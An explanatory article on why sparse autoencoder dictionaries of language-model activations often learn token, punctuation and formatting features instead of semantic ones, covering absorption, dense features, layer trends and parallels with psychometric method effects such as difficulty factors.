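# Telling surface-form features from semantic features in learned dictionaries

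## What a learned dictionary is, and what it means for a feature to be semantic

A learned dictionary, or sparse dictionary, is a large set of directions that researchers extract from a language model's internal activity, chosen so that a few of them are enough to describe the activity at any one moment. Each direction is called a feature, and most features have a short label, such as "Arabic text" or "backtracking". These labels make it easy to mistake a feature that responds to a particular word for one that represents a concept. For example, the speaker in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" backtracks, giving up one approach and going back for a different one, without using the word "wait". "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but no backtracking. A semantic feature for backtracking should fire on the first sentence but not the second.

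If the feature represents backtracking, it should fire on the text about the blocked route and not on the text about the entrance. But a feature that detects only the word "wait" can be given the same label, because models that reason at length often write "Wait, that's wrong" just before they change course. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this word as its example. A "wait" detector separates reasoning from ordinary text very well. Amplifying it makes the model write "wait" more often, and the output may then look more reflective, even though the feature encodes nothing about reflection. Here "wait" is a cue, meaning a word, phrase or mark that often accompanies a concept but is not the concept itself.

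### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or sometimes single bytes. At each of its layers, the model computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token. This vector is called the token's activation. In Gemma-2-9b, the open model that Kim, Lee and colleagues examined in *DECODE* (2026), it has 3,584 numbers. The activation also depends on earlier tokens, so "wait" has a different activation in a request to a visitor than in the middle of a proof. An activation can therefore carry both spelling and meaning, mixed together.

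Looking at neuron activations one at a time rarely shows what a model is representing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons and gives each property its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. Any one passage involves only a few of these properties, so only a few directions should be active at a time, and a method that looks for a sparse description might recover them.

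### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

The tool that researchers most often use for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, a and b are learned offsets, and the function σ sets negative values to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary. Column dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ says how strongly that feature is active, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of directions in which nearly all the weights are zero. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

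L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum of feature activations is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. A high λ loses information, while a low one leaves too many features active to interpret (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). The top-k design needs no penalty because the encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied this design to GPT-2 and GPT-4. A third design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used it for a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. Each dictionary has about 16,000 to a million features, with a target of between 10 and 150 active at once.

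In a toy example, the activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: d₁ = (1, 0) for the word "wait", d₂ = (0, 1) for backtracking, and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for both together. The encoder scores each feature by taking the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction. A top-k limit of one keeps only the highest score.

| Text | Activation | Scores of features 1, 2, 3 | Kept | Rebuilt |
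|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please wait by the entrance" | (3, 0) | 3, 0, 1.8 | feature 1, at 3 | (3, 0) |
| "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" | (0, 4) | 0, 4, 3.2 | feature 2, at 4 | (0, 4) |
| "Wait, that's wrong; try the other route" | (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | feature 3, at 5 | (3, 4) |

All three reconstructions are exact. Replacing the limit with the penalty still favors feature 3 for (3, 4), because it rebuilds the activation alone with a penalty of 5λ, while features 1 and 2 together incur 7λ. If the last activation had been (3, 5), feature 3 would have scored 5.8 and rebuilt (3.48, 4.64), leaving a squared error of 0.36.

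Feature 2 in the table is a backtracking feature, but it doesn't activate on "Wait, that's wrong" because feature 3 covers that case instead. This is a small example of absorption, in which a specialised feature also represents a broader property. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns against assuming that information is absent because a feature is inactive.

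Neither term of the loss measures meaning. Training favours a direction that lowers the reconstruction error with little added sparsity penalty, whether it corresponds to an idea or to a letter. Ma and colleagues prove for a simplified model that sparsity favours a stable cue over the varied wordings around it. An early post, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, decomposes the last token of "Let u be f(8). Let w" into 4 times a feature for the letter "w" plus 7 times a feature for "Let" followed by a variable name. Both features are interpretable, and both concern how the text is written. McDougall and colleagues call learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the conceptual features that the model is supposed to contain. More commonly, "feature" means any entry of the dictionary, which is harmless as long as readers don't take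 it to mean "concept".

### Where the labels come from

Training does not name the features, and there are too many to label by hand, so a language model writes the labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) traces the procedure to work on single neurons by Bills and colleagues in 2023. Bricken and colleagues applied it to SAE features, and later projects ran it on millions of them. In the simplest version, a program runs a large corpus through the model being studied and collects the texts that activate the feature most strongly. A language model then uses those texts to write a description, typically 10 to 20 tokens long according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). To score the description, a model given only that description predicts where the feature will fire in other texts. Bricken and colleagues compared 540 such predictions per feature with the true values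 and used the rank correlation as the score.

Many neurons that respond to several unrelated things appear to have a single meaning when judged only by the texts that activate them most strongly. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled evenly across the whole range of activation, and Kim and colleagues similarly took five examples from each quarter of the range.

However, wider sampling does not separate a concept from its usual cue. Suppose twenty texts activate a feature, and each contains both the word "wait" and a change of course. The labels "the word 'wait'" and "backtracking" both fit all twenty. Several common scores then measure how well a label distinguishes these texts from others that don't activate the feature, which are usually drawn at random from the corpus. If twenty such texts contain neither the word nor any backtracking, both labels classify all forty texts correctly.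 Scoring token by token helps a little, since a word detector peaks on the word itself, but a true backtracking feature may well peak there too. A text with the cue but not the concept, or the concept but not the cue, would show which label is right, but the standard procedure does not look for such texts.

The cue doesn't have to be a word. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a hypothetical SAE trained on texts in which profession and gender are closely correlated. An intervention that relies on the resulting feature may fail when the model processes texts without that correlation. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a feature's description as a hypothesis. They consider the evidence for a label weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and ask for hard negatives and counterexamples before calling it strong.

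### Surface features and semantic features

Surface form is how a text is written, as opposed to what it says. It covers tokens, spelling, script, punctuation, markup, layout and fixed phrases. A feature is a surface feature if a rule about surface form alone explains its activation. Bricken and colleagues documented a clear case in a one-layer model, a feature that fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script. Text in that script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those where its activation was above 5. A rule based only on character codes correlated with the feature at 0.74. Even so, the feature does not fire on all text in the script. Another feature fires instead on the Arabic prefix for "the".

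A semantic feature fires on a stated meaning even when the form changes, and does not fire when the form is present without the meaning. A semantic feature for backtracking would have to fire on the blocked route in any rendering of the same content, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a bulleted version, and not fire on the visitor at the entrance. Ma and colleagues set similar conditions for a "genuine reasoning feature". It must activate reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, must not respond to stock phrases such as "therefore" in text without reasoning, and must stay stable when a paraphrase keeps the logic but changes the style.

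The definition requires a stated meaning because we otherwise can't tell which changes of form should leave the feature's activation unchanged, and a test that suits one claim is wrong for another. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, for example, that a feature described as lexical need not stay active when a word is replaced.

Many features fit neither definition. Bricken and colleagues found one for the word "the" in mathematical text, and in a larger dictionary they found more than a hundred that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. If such a feature depends on the topic, a rule about form alone can't explain it, but it also doesn't respond to the topic in sentences without the word. Feature 3 in the toy dictionary also mixes form and meaning, and an accurate label for such a feature names both. The format of a label doesn't show which kind of feature it describes. *SAGE* (2025),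 for example, defines the labelling task as describing the "semantic or structural" patterns that activate a feature, so the same task covers both kinds.

### Three different things that people call artifacts

The word "artifact" covers three situations that call for different responses, and dismissing every feature that follows a comma or a tag as an artifact would conflate them.

Some surface-form features capture properties that the model really represents. To predict the next token, a model has to keep track of scripts, brackets, line breaks and markup. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic-script feature from a model's activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, so it was using that information. Such a feature is a correct finding about the model and not a defect in the dictionary. But it is a mistake to treat the feature as a concept, for instance by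 reading the Arabic-script feature as a sign that the text discusses the Arab world.

Some directions in a dictionary are products of its training. In the dictionary that Kim and colleagues examined, one feature fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but seems to skip "state", which has its own feature. Nothing about language suggests this boundary, and each feature looks sound until it is compared with the other. Features that never fire are a clearer example. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they persist because an inactive feature receives no corrective signal, so its encoder weights cannot move towards anything useful.

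*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature labelled "third-person singular verbs" that did not activate on texts fitting that label. Its actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. The feature was consistent, but its label was too general.

How common is each fault? Kim and colleagues had three experts sort all 16,384 features of one Gemma-2-9b dictionary, with these results:

| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
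|---|---|---|---|
| The label fits | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| The label misses a surface pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| The label misses a topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| The activations show no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

The experts agree that incoherent activation is the main fault, affecting 43% to 46% of features, and better labels cannot fix it. The counts of missed surface patterns are much less reliable. Each expert judged only about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest, so the counts of 70, 1,187 and 820 are based on three, six and four examples respectively. One expert also remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones. If that holds generally, human reviewers will tend to miss surface patterns, as the automatic labels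 do.

### The same problem in mental testing

Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental attributes, faced this problem decades earlier. A trait is the property a test is meant to measure, such as anxiety or verbal ability. A method is the way of collecting the information. For example, *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* describes assessing an employee's skill at resolving conflicts through reports from the employee, a colleague or a supervisor. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that describes many correlated measurements as weighted sums of a few unobserved factors. It closely resembles a sparse dictionary, since both find their dimensions from statistical regularities and leave people to name them afterwards. It can also go wrong in a similar way. As *Examining Method Effect of Synonym and Antonym Test in Verbal Abilities Measure* notes, it can group questions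 by their wording instead of their content. As a remedy, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. For a feature, the trait is the concept its label names, and the methods are different ways of expressing that concept.

### The order of the tests

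It makes sense to test the dictionary before any single feature. Comparing it with a random baseline, a dictionary or model with random values in place of its learned ones, shows what scores arise without learning, and retraining it shows which directions recur. Features that pass can then be tested on texts that contain their cue without the concept, such as "Please wait by the entrance". This takes little work and eliminates many candidates. The blocked-route test, which keeps the concept but changes the wording, script or language, is harder and takes more work, so it is used only on the features that remain. The trait-method matrix comes after that because it needs several concepts, each in several renderings, to test whether a feature follows its own concept more closely than a shared form. The results then provide a basis for deciding whether to use the feature to monitor a model or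 to steer it, which means changing the model's output by adding the feature's direction to its activations or removing it.

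## Why sparse dictionaries learn formatting, tokenization and punctuation

### Frequent tokens repay a feature of their own

An SAE's training loss is an average over tokens. Every comma, line break and "the" in the corpus adds its own reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, while a rare concept contributes only at the few tokens where it appears. A feature therefore lowers the loss by roughly the error it removes when it fires, multiplied by how often it fires. A feature that removes a squared error of 1 on 1% of tokens lowers the average loss by 0.01. A feature for a concept that appears at one token in 100,000 would have to remove a squared error of 1,000 each time to lower it as much.

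Real corpora are even more lopsided. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) counted n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in a public collection of web pages. Many n-grams occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary one.

This imbalance matters more because token identity makes up a substantial part of each activation. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the activations at the end of 38,000 prompts with the activations that single tokens produce on their own. They found very similar directions at every layer they examined, and the prompt's own last token was often close to the best match. A longer post on the method, also titled *Tokenized SAEs*, adds that the last few tokens approximate the activation well in squared error, but a model running on that approximation predicts text less well. The model therefore needs the rest of the context, but leaving it out adds little to the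 squared error that the SAE's loss measures.

In res-jb, a public set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. Reconstruction is also more accurate for frequent tokens than for rare ones, as expected if the dictionary had memorized the frequent ones.

To act on this explanation, they gave the dictionary the token's identity for free. A tokenized SAE adds a lookup table with one learned vector w for each token t in the vocabulary:

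x̂ = Df + b + w(t)

The encoder stays the same. Since the table already supplies a typical activation for the current token, a feature that only rebuilds that token no longer lowers the loss by much. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features, and under 5% of their features responded strongly to any single token shown alone. The researchers also rated 20 features from each dictionary, without knowing which dictionary they came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). For the top-k design, the average rose from 1.7 in the ordinary dictionary to 3.0 in the tokenized one. Twenty features is a small sample, but the experiment as a whole is better evidence than a correlation with frequency, because removing the reward for token features removed most of them. A drawback is that the tokenized dictionaries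 generally had more features that never fire.

### How many features detect a single token?

Which features count as single-token depends heavily on the definition. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 3.9 million features from six models in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They count a feature as single-token if its 20 strongest activations pass three checks. The gap between the highest and second-highest activations must be at least 30% of the highest, one token and its variants must account for at least 60% of the 20 activations, and that token must be a complete word.

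Only 364 of the roughly 295,000 features for GPT-2 small pass the strict test, and 91% of those are in layer 0, the earliest layer. Without the complete-word requirement, the count rises to 4,227. That requirement excludes word fragments. It also excludes most punctuation, because tokenizers mark a complete word by the space before it, and a comma or full stop usually has none. The strict count therefore omits many of the features most relevant to this section. Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate for the same family of dictionaries is far higher because they use a looser criterion, whether a feature helps to rebuild a common token, and one feature can do that for several tokens.

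A smaller study, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, covered 3.5 million features in five models and also found single-token features concentrated in layer 0. Cho and colleagues found that this holds for GPT-2 small, but that in Gemma models these features are spread over layers 0 to 4. Both studies report that single-token features are about 46 times more common in Gemma Scope, Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2, than in LlamaScope, a set for Llama 3.1. Part of that gap comes from the detection method, because LlamaScope's activations went through a conversion that distorts the checks. A search based on feature directions instead of activations found 2,872 single-token features in LlamaScope.

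Frequency alone does not determine which tokens get a feature. Tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency account for 66.5% of single-token features, against 26.7% of the comparison group. Cho and colleagues reject a model in which features are proportional to token frequency. A likely reason is that the most common words get many features instead of one, like the hundred or so features for "the" in different contexts that Bricken and colleagues found.

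These features also affect the model's output. When Cho and colleagues removed a single-token feature's contribution from the activations, the model's score for that token fell significantly more than with a matched control in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and dictionary. The drop was largest for digits and function words. In LlamaScope, however, the token's rank usually changed little, so other features seem to carry much of the same information.

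### Stable cues and varied wordings

Frequency explains why a dictionary has a feature for "wait". It doesn't explain why a dictionary trained on long reasoning texts, where backtracking is also common, might have no feature for backtracking. The theorem that Ma and colleagues prove addresses this case. They model the activation for a passage of reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of the cue and g stands for everything that differs between one passage and another, such as phrasing and the order of steps. The vector g has a component along each of k − 1 further directions, v₂ to vₖ, all perpendicular to v₁ and to one another. Each component is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(k − 1). The expected squared length of g is therefore 1 however many directions there are. The numbers a and b set the strengths of the two parts.

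The dictionary in this model is perfect, in that its features are exactly v₁ to vₖ. The only question is what activations z the sparsity penalty leaves. They minimize

‖h − Wz‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₖ|)

where the columns of W are the k directions. Because these are perpendicular, the problem splits into one small problem per direction. If h has component x along a direction, the best z minimizes (z − x)² + λ|z|. For positive x, setting the derivative 2(z − x) + λ to zero gives z = x − λ/2, and if x is smaller than λ/2 the best choice is z = 0. Negative components behave the same way with the sign reversed. The penalty thus takes λ/2 off every component and deletes any component smaller than that.

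The cue loses λ/2 once. The varied part loses it on each of its k − 1 components, whose typical size is only b/√(k − 1). What matters is the ratio of the cut-off to that typical size:

u = λ·√(k − 1)/(2b)

Theorem 3.1 bounds the energy, or expected squared length, that survives from the varied part. It is at most

b²·√(2/π)·exp(−u²/2)/u

Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, so that both parts start with an energy of 1 and the cut-off is 0.1. The cue keeps an activation of 0.9 and so an energy of 0.81, whatever the value of k. The varied part does much worse:

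| Directions in the varied part, k − 1 | Typical component | u | Energy kept, upper bound | Energy kept, exact expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 900 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

The last column comes from averaging the squared remainder over the normal distribution, and shows that the bound is loose. With 900 directions, the code keeps four-fifths of the cue's energy and almost nothing of the rest.

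A second result covers top-k dictionaries with K active features. Such a dictionary keeps the cue in full if it is among the K largest components, and keeps at most a share K·(2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)/(k − 1) of the varied part. For 900 directions, this bound is 0.19 when K is 10, but it is 0.94 when K is 50 and then rules out almost nothing. The effect is therefore clearest when very few features may be active. Neither result covers the JumpReLU dictionaries in Ma and colleagues' main experiments, although a JumpReLU threshold also removes small components.

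The most important assumption is that the behaviour has no stable direction of its own, so that everything in h apart from the cue is noise spread evenly over the remaining directions. If every passage with backtracking also shared a component of size c along one more perpendicular direction, then by the same calculation c − λ/2 of it would survive, just as a − λ/2 of the cue does. With c = 0.5, that preserves 0.16 of an original energy of 0.25. Sparsity therefore favours stable components over scattered ones, and it favours the cue over the concept only if the model has no consistent direction for the concept. Ma and colleagues investigate whether it has one by inserting cue words into ordinary text and paraphrasing passages of reasoning.

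The theorem also assumes a finished dictionary, so it doesn't show which directions training would find. A real dictionary has far more directions than the activation has dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, and some may represent common combinations of properties. Ma and colleagues call their theory's value "motivational", which seems right, because the theory identifies a pressure that could produce "wait" features but doesn't show that this pressure produced any particular one.

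### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary has room for narrower features, and many of these respond to particular tokens and spellings. This is an instance of feature splitting, in which one feature of a small dictionary corresponds to several in a larger one, as when "math" divides into "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a split based only on form. In a dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with a capital "L". Dooms and Wilhelm found that the larger the dictionary for GPT-2 small, the fewer different tokens its features responded to.

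Dictionaries also split punctuation across several features. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists three features whose labels all describe the full stop at the end of a sentence, and several others for sentence boundaries more broadly. The labels hardly distinguish them, so either the dictionary holds near-duplicates or the features differ in a way the labels don't describe.

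Splitting is mostly harmless, because the narrower features remain easy to recognize. Absorption, which appeared in the toy dictionary with "wait" and backtracking, is worse because it leaves a gap in a feature that otherwise looks reliable. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it in an artificial setting with four perpendicular directions. When the four properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made property 1 occur only with property 0. The feature for property 0 stopped firing whenever property 1 was present, and the feature for property 1 came to represent both. As in the toy dictionary, the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two.

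Chanin and colleagues give an example from a real model, a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on tokens beginning with "S". It detects them well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A different feature, specific to "short" and its variants, fires instead. To test whether this feature carried the first-letter information, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. The "short" feature's direction had only about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with the probe, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's tendency to name the correct first letter. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the feature's direction,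 removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

The model therefore still represented the first letter of "short", but the dictionary encoded it in an unexpected latent. Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

In this example both the general and the specific feature concern spelling, but in the toy dictionary the general feature was a concept, backtracking. A concept feature may therefore fail to activate on some of the most obvious examples of its concept, while a feature that looks like a word detector carries part of the meaning. Ma and colleagues' mechanism, by contrast, does not require a specific feature nested within a general one, and it operates even when the dictionary contains all the right directions.

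Sometimes the general feature wins instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for that outcome, in which apple, banana and pear collapse into one shared direction for fruit. Their condition follows from counting costs when the penalty is a fixed charge λ per active feature. If k members of a family are active together and each has a distinctive part of size α, separate features cost kλ and leave no error. The shared feature alone costs λ and leaves a squared error of kα². It is cheaper when

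λ > α²·k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 with two active members and 0.375 with three. With one active member, no penalty is high enough to favor the general feature, because either option uses a single feature and the specific one leaves less error. Token identity is always a one-member case, because each position in a text holds exactly one token. By this accounting, a feature for the token itself beats one for the token's family whenever the dictionary has room for it.

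### Features that fire on a large share of tokens

SAEs typically contain dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on half of them. This is surprising because a feature incurs the sparsity penalty whenever it fires, so one might expect training to eliminate features that fire this often. Some researchers have treated dense features as defects and penalized them during training.

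Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features come from the model's activations or from an accident of training. Starting with a dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, they removed from the activations the directions spanned by its dense features, then trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again. Both results held for two dictionary sizes, so the source lies in the activations.

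Many dense features concern form. Some track how far the current token is from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. Such a count is useful at every token, because a model can't predict a full stop well without some idea of how long the sentence has been running. The features that track paragraphs didn't respond to line breaks that the researchers had inserted only for formatting. A rule based on the line-break character would therefore misdescribe these features, even though they do depend on the text's layout.

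Another group of features affects the prediction of the next token. In layer 25, Sun and colleagues found 114 features that raise or lower the scores of large sets of tokens with the same first letter, and 21 of these are dense. A text that activates one of these features may not contain the letter, so a label based only on activating texts could easily miss what the feature does.

Dense features in the middle layers are harder to classify. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered with pairs of this kind and had a language model judge whether the output matched the feature's activating examples. The model gave an uncertain answer for 2% to 5% of outputs when the examples came from the same text, but for 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Such features appear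 to follow content, but they have no fixed meaning across texts, so they can't count as semantic features in the sense used here.

The retraining experiment shows that the activations contain a signal that is nearly always present, but not that each dense feature matches one variable in the model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that different directions within the same space could reconstruct the activations equally well. They also explain fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

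### When a full stop carries the meaning of a sentence

A feature that fires only on full stops might respond to the meaning of the sentence before them, even though it looks like a surface feature. The model's activation at a full stop depends on all the preceding text, and the model could use that position to store a summary of the sentence that has just ended.

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's activations, to measure how much of that text the activations retain. Determiners, such as "the", and punctuation gave the best reconstructions, while nouns gave some of the worst. The pattern appeared across the OPT, Phi and Llama families. However, the model does not necessarily use all the information that a trained decoder can recover.

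They also deleted all punctuation from test questions. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on a test with long texts. The larger loss on long texts fits the idea that punctuation helps the model store context. But deleting punctuation also makes text harder to parse and unlike the model's training data, which could lower accuracy on its own.

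Interventions inside the model avoid that problem because they don't change the text. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They then set to zero either the activations of full stops and question marks or those of all other tokens, one layer at a time. The full stops and question marks were necessary and sufficient for correct answers in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

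Most of the GPT-2 result is due to the question mark. It ends the prompt, where the model has to assemble its answer, so finding the answer there is not surprising. Full stops on their own were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the activation at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one from after "Ben is purple", then asked whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that followed the swapped-in sentence rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it hardly changed in Gemma.

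Full stops can therefore carry the content of a sentence, at least in some models and layers. The evidence is weakest for Gemma, the family behind many of the public dictionaries, but the models tested were fine-tuned for one narrow task, so the result may not hold for Gemma in general. This means that the token a feature fires on is not enough to classify it. A rule about form can explain a feature that fires on nearly all full stops, but not one that fires only on full stops after a certain kind of statement. The several full-stop features in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* could be of either kind, and researchers would have to compare the sentences before the full stops to find out.

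### How the mix changes with layer

Surface features are most prominent near the input and the output, but for different reasons. The earliest activations are close to the token's own embedding, the vector the model looks up for it before adding any context. In GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues found no close match in layer 1 for 86.8% of layer 0's features. They interpret this as a shift from representing individual tokens to combining information across positions. Dooms and Wilhelm found that by layer 8, about 24% of the features in res-jb respond to no common short n-gram, and they found more interesting semantic behaviour among these. In the final layers, the model has to predict a specific next token, and features such as those for first letters appear.

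Ma and colleagues measured this pattern in Gemma-3-4B by calculating the share of each feature's total activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens. The share was lowest in the middle layers, which makes them the best place to look for features that follow meaning. But a low share is only weak evidence that a feature follows meaning. A feature that counts tokens since the last full stop would also have a low share, because it fires on whatever words occupy those positions.

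Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found that features specific to one language lie mostly in the middle to late layers of Llama 3.2 1B, while features shared by 9 to 15 languages lie in the early to middle layers. They see this as support for the view that early layers convert text into a language-independent representation and late layers convert it back. But their search kept only features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language, which would exclude most specific concepts. Some of the shared early features may respond to things many languages write the same way, such as digits and commas.

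## What psychometrics learned about factors produced by the form of a test

A test score can be stable and orderly for reasons unrelated to the trait the test is named for, much as a feature can fire reliably on a word that accompanies a concept rather than on the concept itself. Psychologists first noticed this in people's ratings of one another, and later in questionnaires and ability tests.

### Halo effects and response sets

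In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo effects, in which a rater's general impression of someone affects the ratings of particular qualities. Campbell and Fiske recount one of his examples, a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. Thorndike thought this unreasonably high, but his only basis was common sense. Ratings alone can't show whether the two qualities are really related or whether the raters' general impressions produced the correlation, so Campbell and Fiske wanted several traits measured by several methods.

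In 1946, Lee Cronbach argued more generally that a test score combines effects of the questions' content with effects of their form. Testers had usually assumed that the content determined what a test measured. Cronbach used the term "response set" for a habit or temporary inclination that makes a person answer differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form.

Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets* lists about a dozen kinds of response set. For example, people differ in whether they guess or leave a blank when unsure, and in whether they prefer the ends or the middle of a rating scale. Two people with identical interests will get different scores if one marks "like" for anything tolerable and the other only for things they actively want. The best-known kind is acquiescence, the tendency to agree or answer "true" whatever the statement, which operates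 mainly when people are unsure. A student who knows nothing and always answers "true" gets full marks on the true statements and none on the false ones, so only the false statements separate that student from a good one.

Response sets are often stable over time and across tests, so consistent results don't rule them out. They also aren't always errors. Campbell and Fiske point out that acquiescence is a nuisance to one tester but the trait another wants to measure.

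### Difficulty factors

Factor analysis added the risk that the form of a test could produce a whole dimension instead of only distorting a score. *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty* (Ferguson, 1941) showed that this can happen even when all the items are of one kind, if they differ in difficulty.

Suppose 90% of people pass an easy item and 10% pass a hard one. The strongest possible link between the two is that everyone who passes the hard item also passes the easy one:

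| | Pass the hard item | Fail the hard item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the easy item | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| Fail the easy item | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

For items with only two outcomes, the ordinary correlation is the phi coefficient. If p and q are the shares of people who pass each item, and r is the share who pass both, then

φ = (r − pq) / √(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q)) = (0.10 − 0.09) / 0.09 = 0.11

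Even if a single ability determined every answer in this table, the correlation could not exceed 0.11. By contrast, two items of equal difficulty can correlate at 1.

If a test has two easy items and two hard ones, all of which depend perfectly on the same ability, the correlation is 1 within each pair and 0.11 between pairs. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings, which measure how strongly each item depends on the factor. The correlation of 1 within each pair requires loadings of 1, but then the correlation between pairs would also be 1, so a second factor is necessary. A principal component analysis of these four items gives one component with 56% of the variance and another, which contrasts easy items with hard ones, with 44%. Adding two items that half of the people pass would produce a third component, and the shares would be 51%, 30%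 and 19%.

The psychologist J. P. Guilford may have encountered this effect earlier the same year. *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?* (Bond, 1994) describes how he analysed ten subtests of pitch discrimination, in which people told apart tones that differed by 0.5 to 30 cycles per second, and found three factors. One had its highest loadings on the easy subtests, another on differences of 5 to 12 cycles, and the third on differences of 2 to 5 cycles. Guilford could not explain the factors but accepted them as distinct abilities. Bond thinks they were far more likely to be three levels of difficulty of one ability. A note printed with the article recommends generating artificial data from a single ability with the same item difficulties, then factor-analysing it to see which factors appear anyway.

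Wherry and Gaylord (1944), in *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests*, replied that Ferguson's dilemma came from an ambiguity. Factor analysts had defined a homogeneous test as one whose correlations need only one factor, but had not specified whether the items had to be alike in content or in difficulty, or which correlation coefficient to use. If the items share content but differ in difficulty, phi coefficients yield extra factors that reflect only difficulty. The tetrachoric correlation avoids this by assuming that a continuous, normally distributed quantity lies behind each yes/no answer and estimating the correlation between those quantities. In the table above, nobody who fails the easy item passes the hard one, so the tetrachoric correlation is 1 and a single factor suffices. Wherry and Gaylord added that there is no reason to use factor analysis to find difficulty, since counting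 passes is easier.

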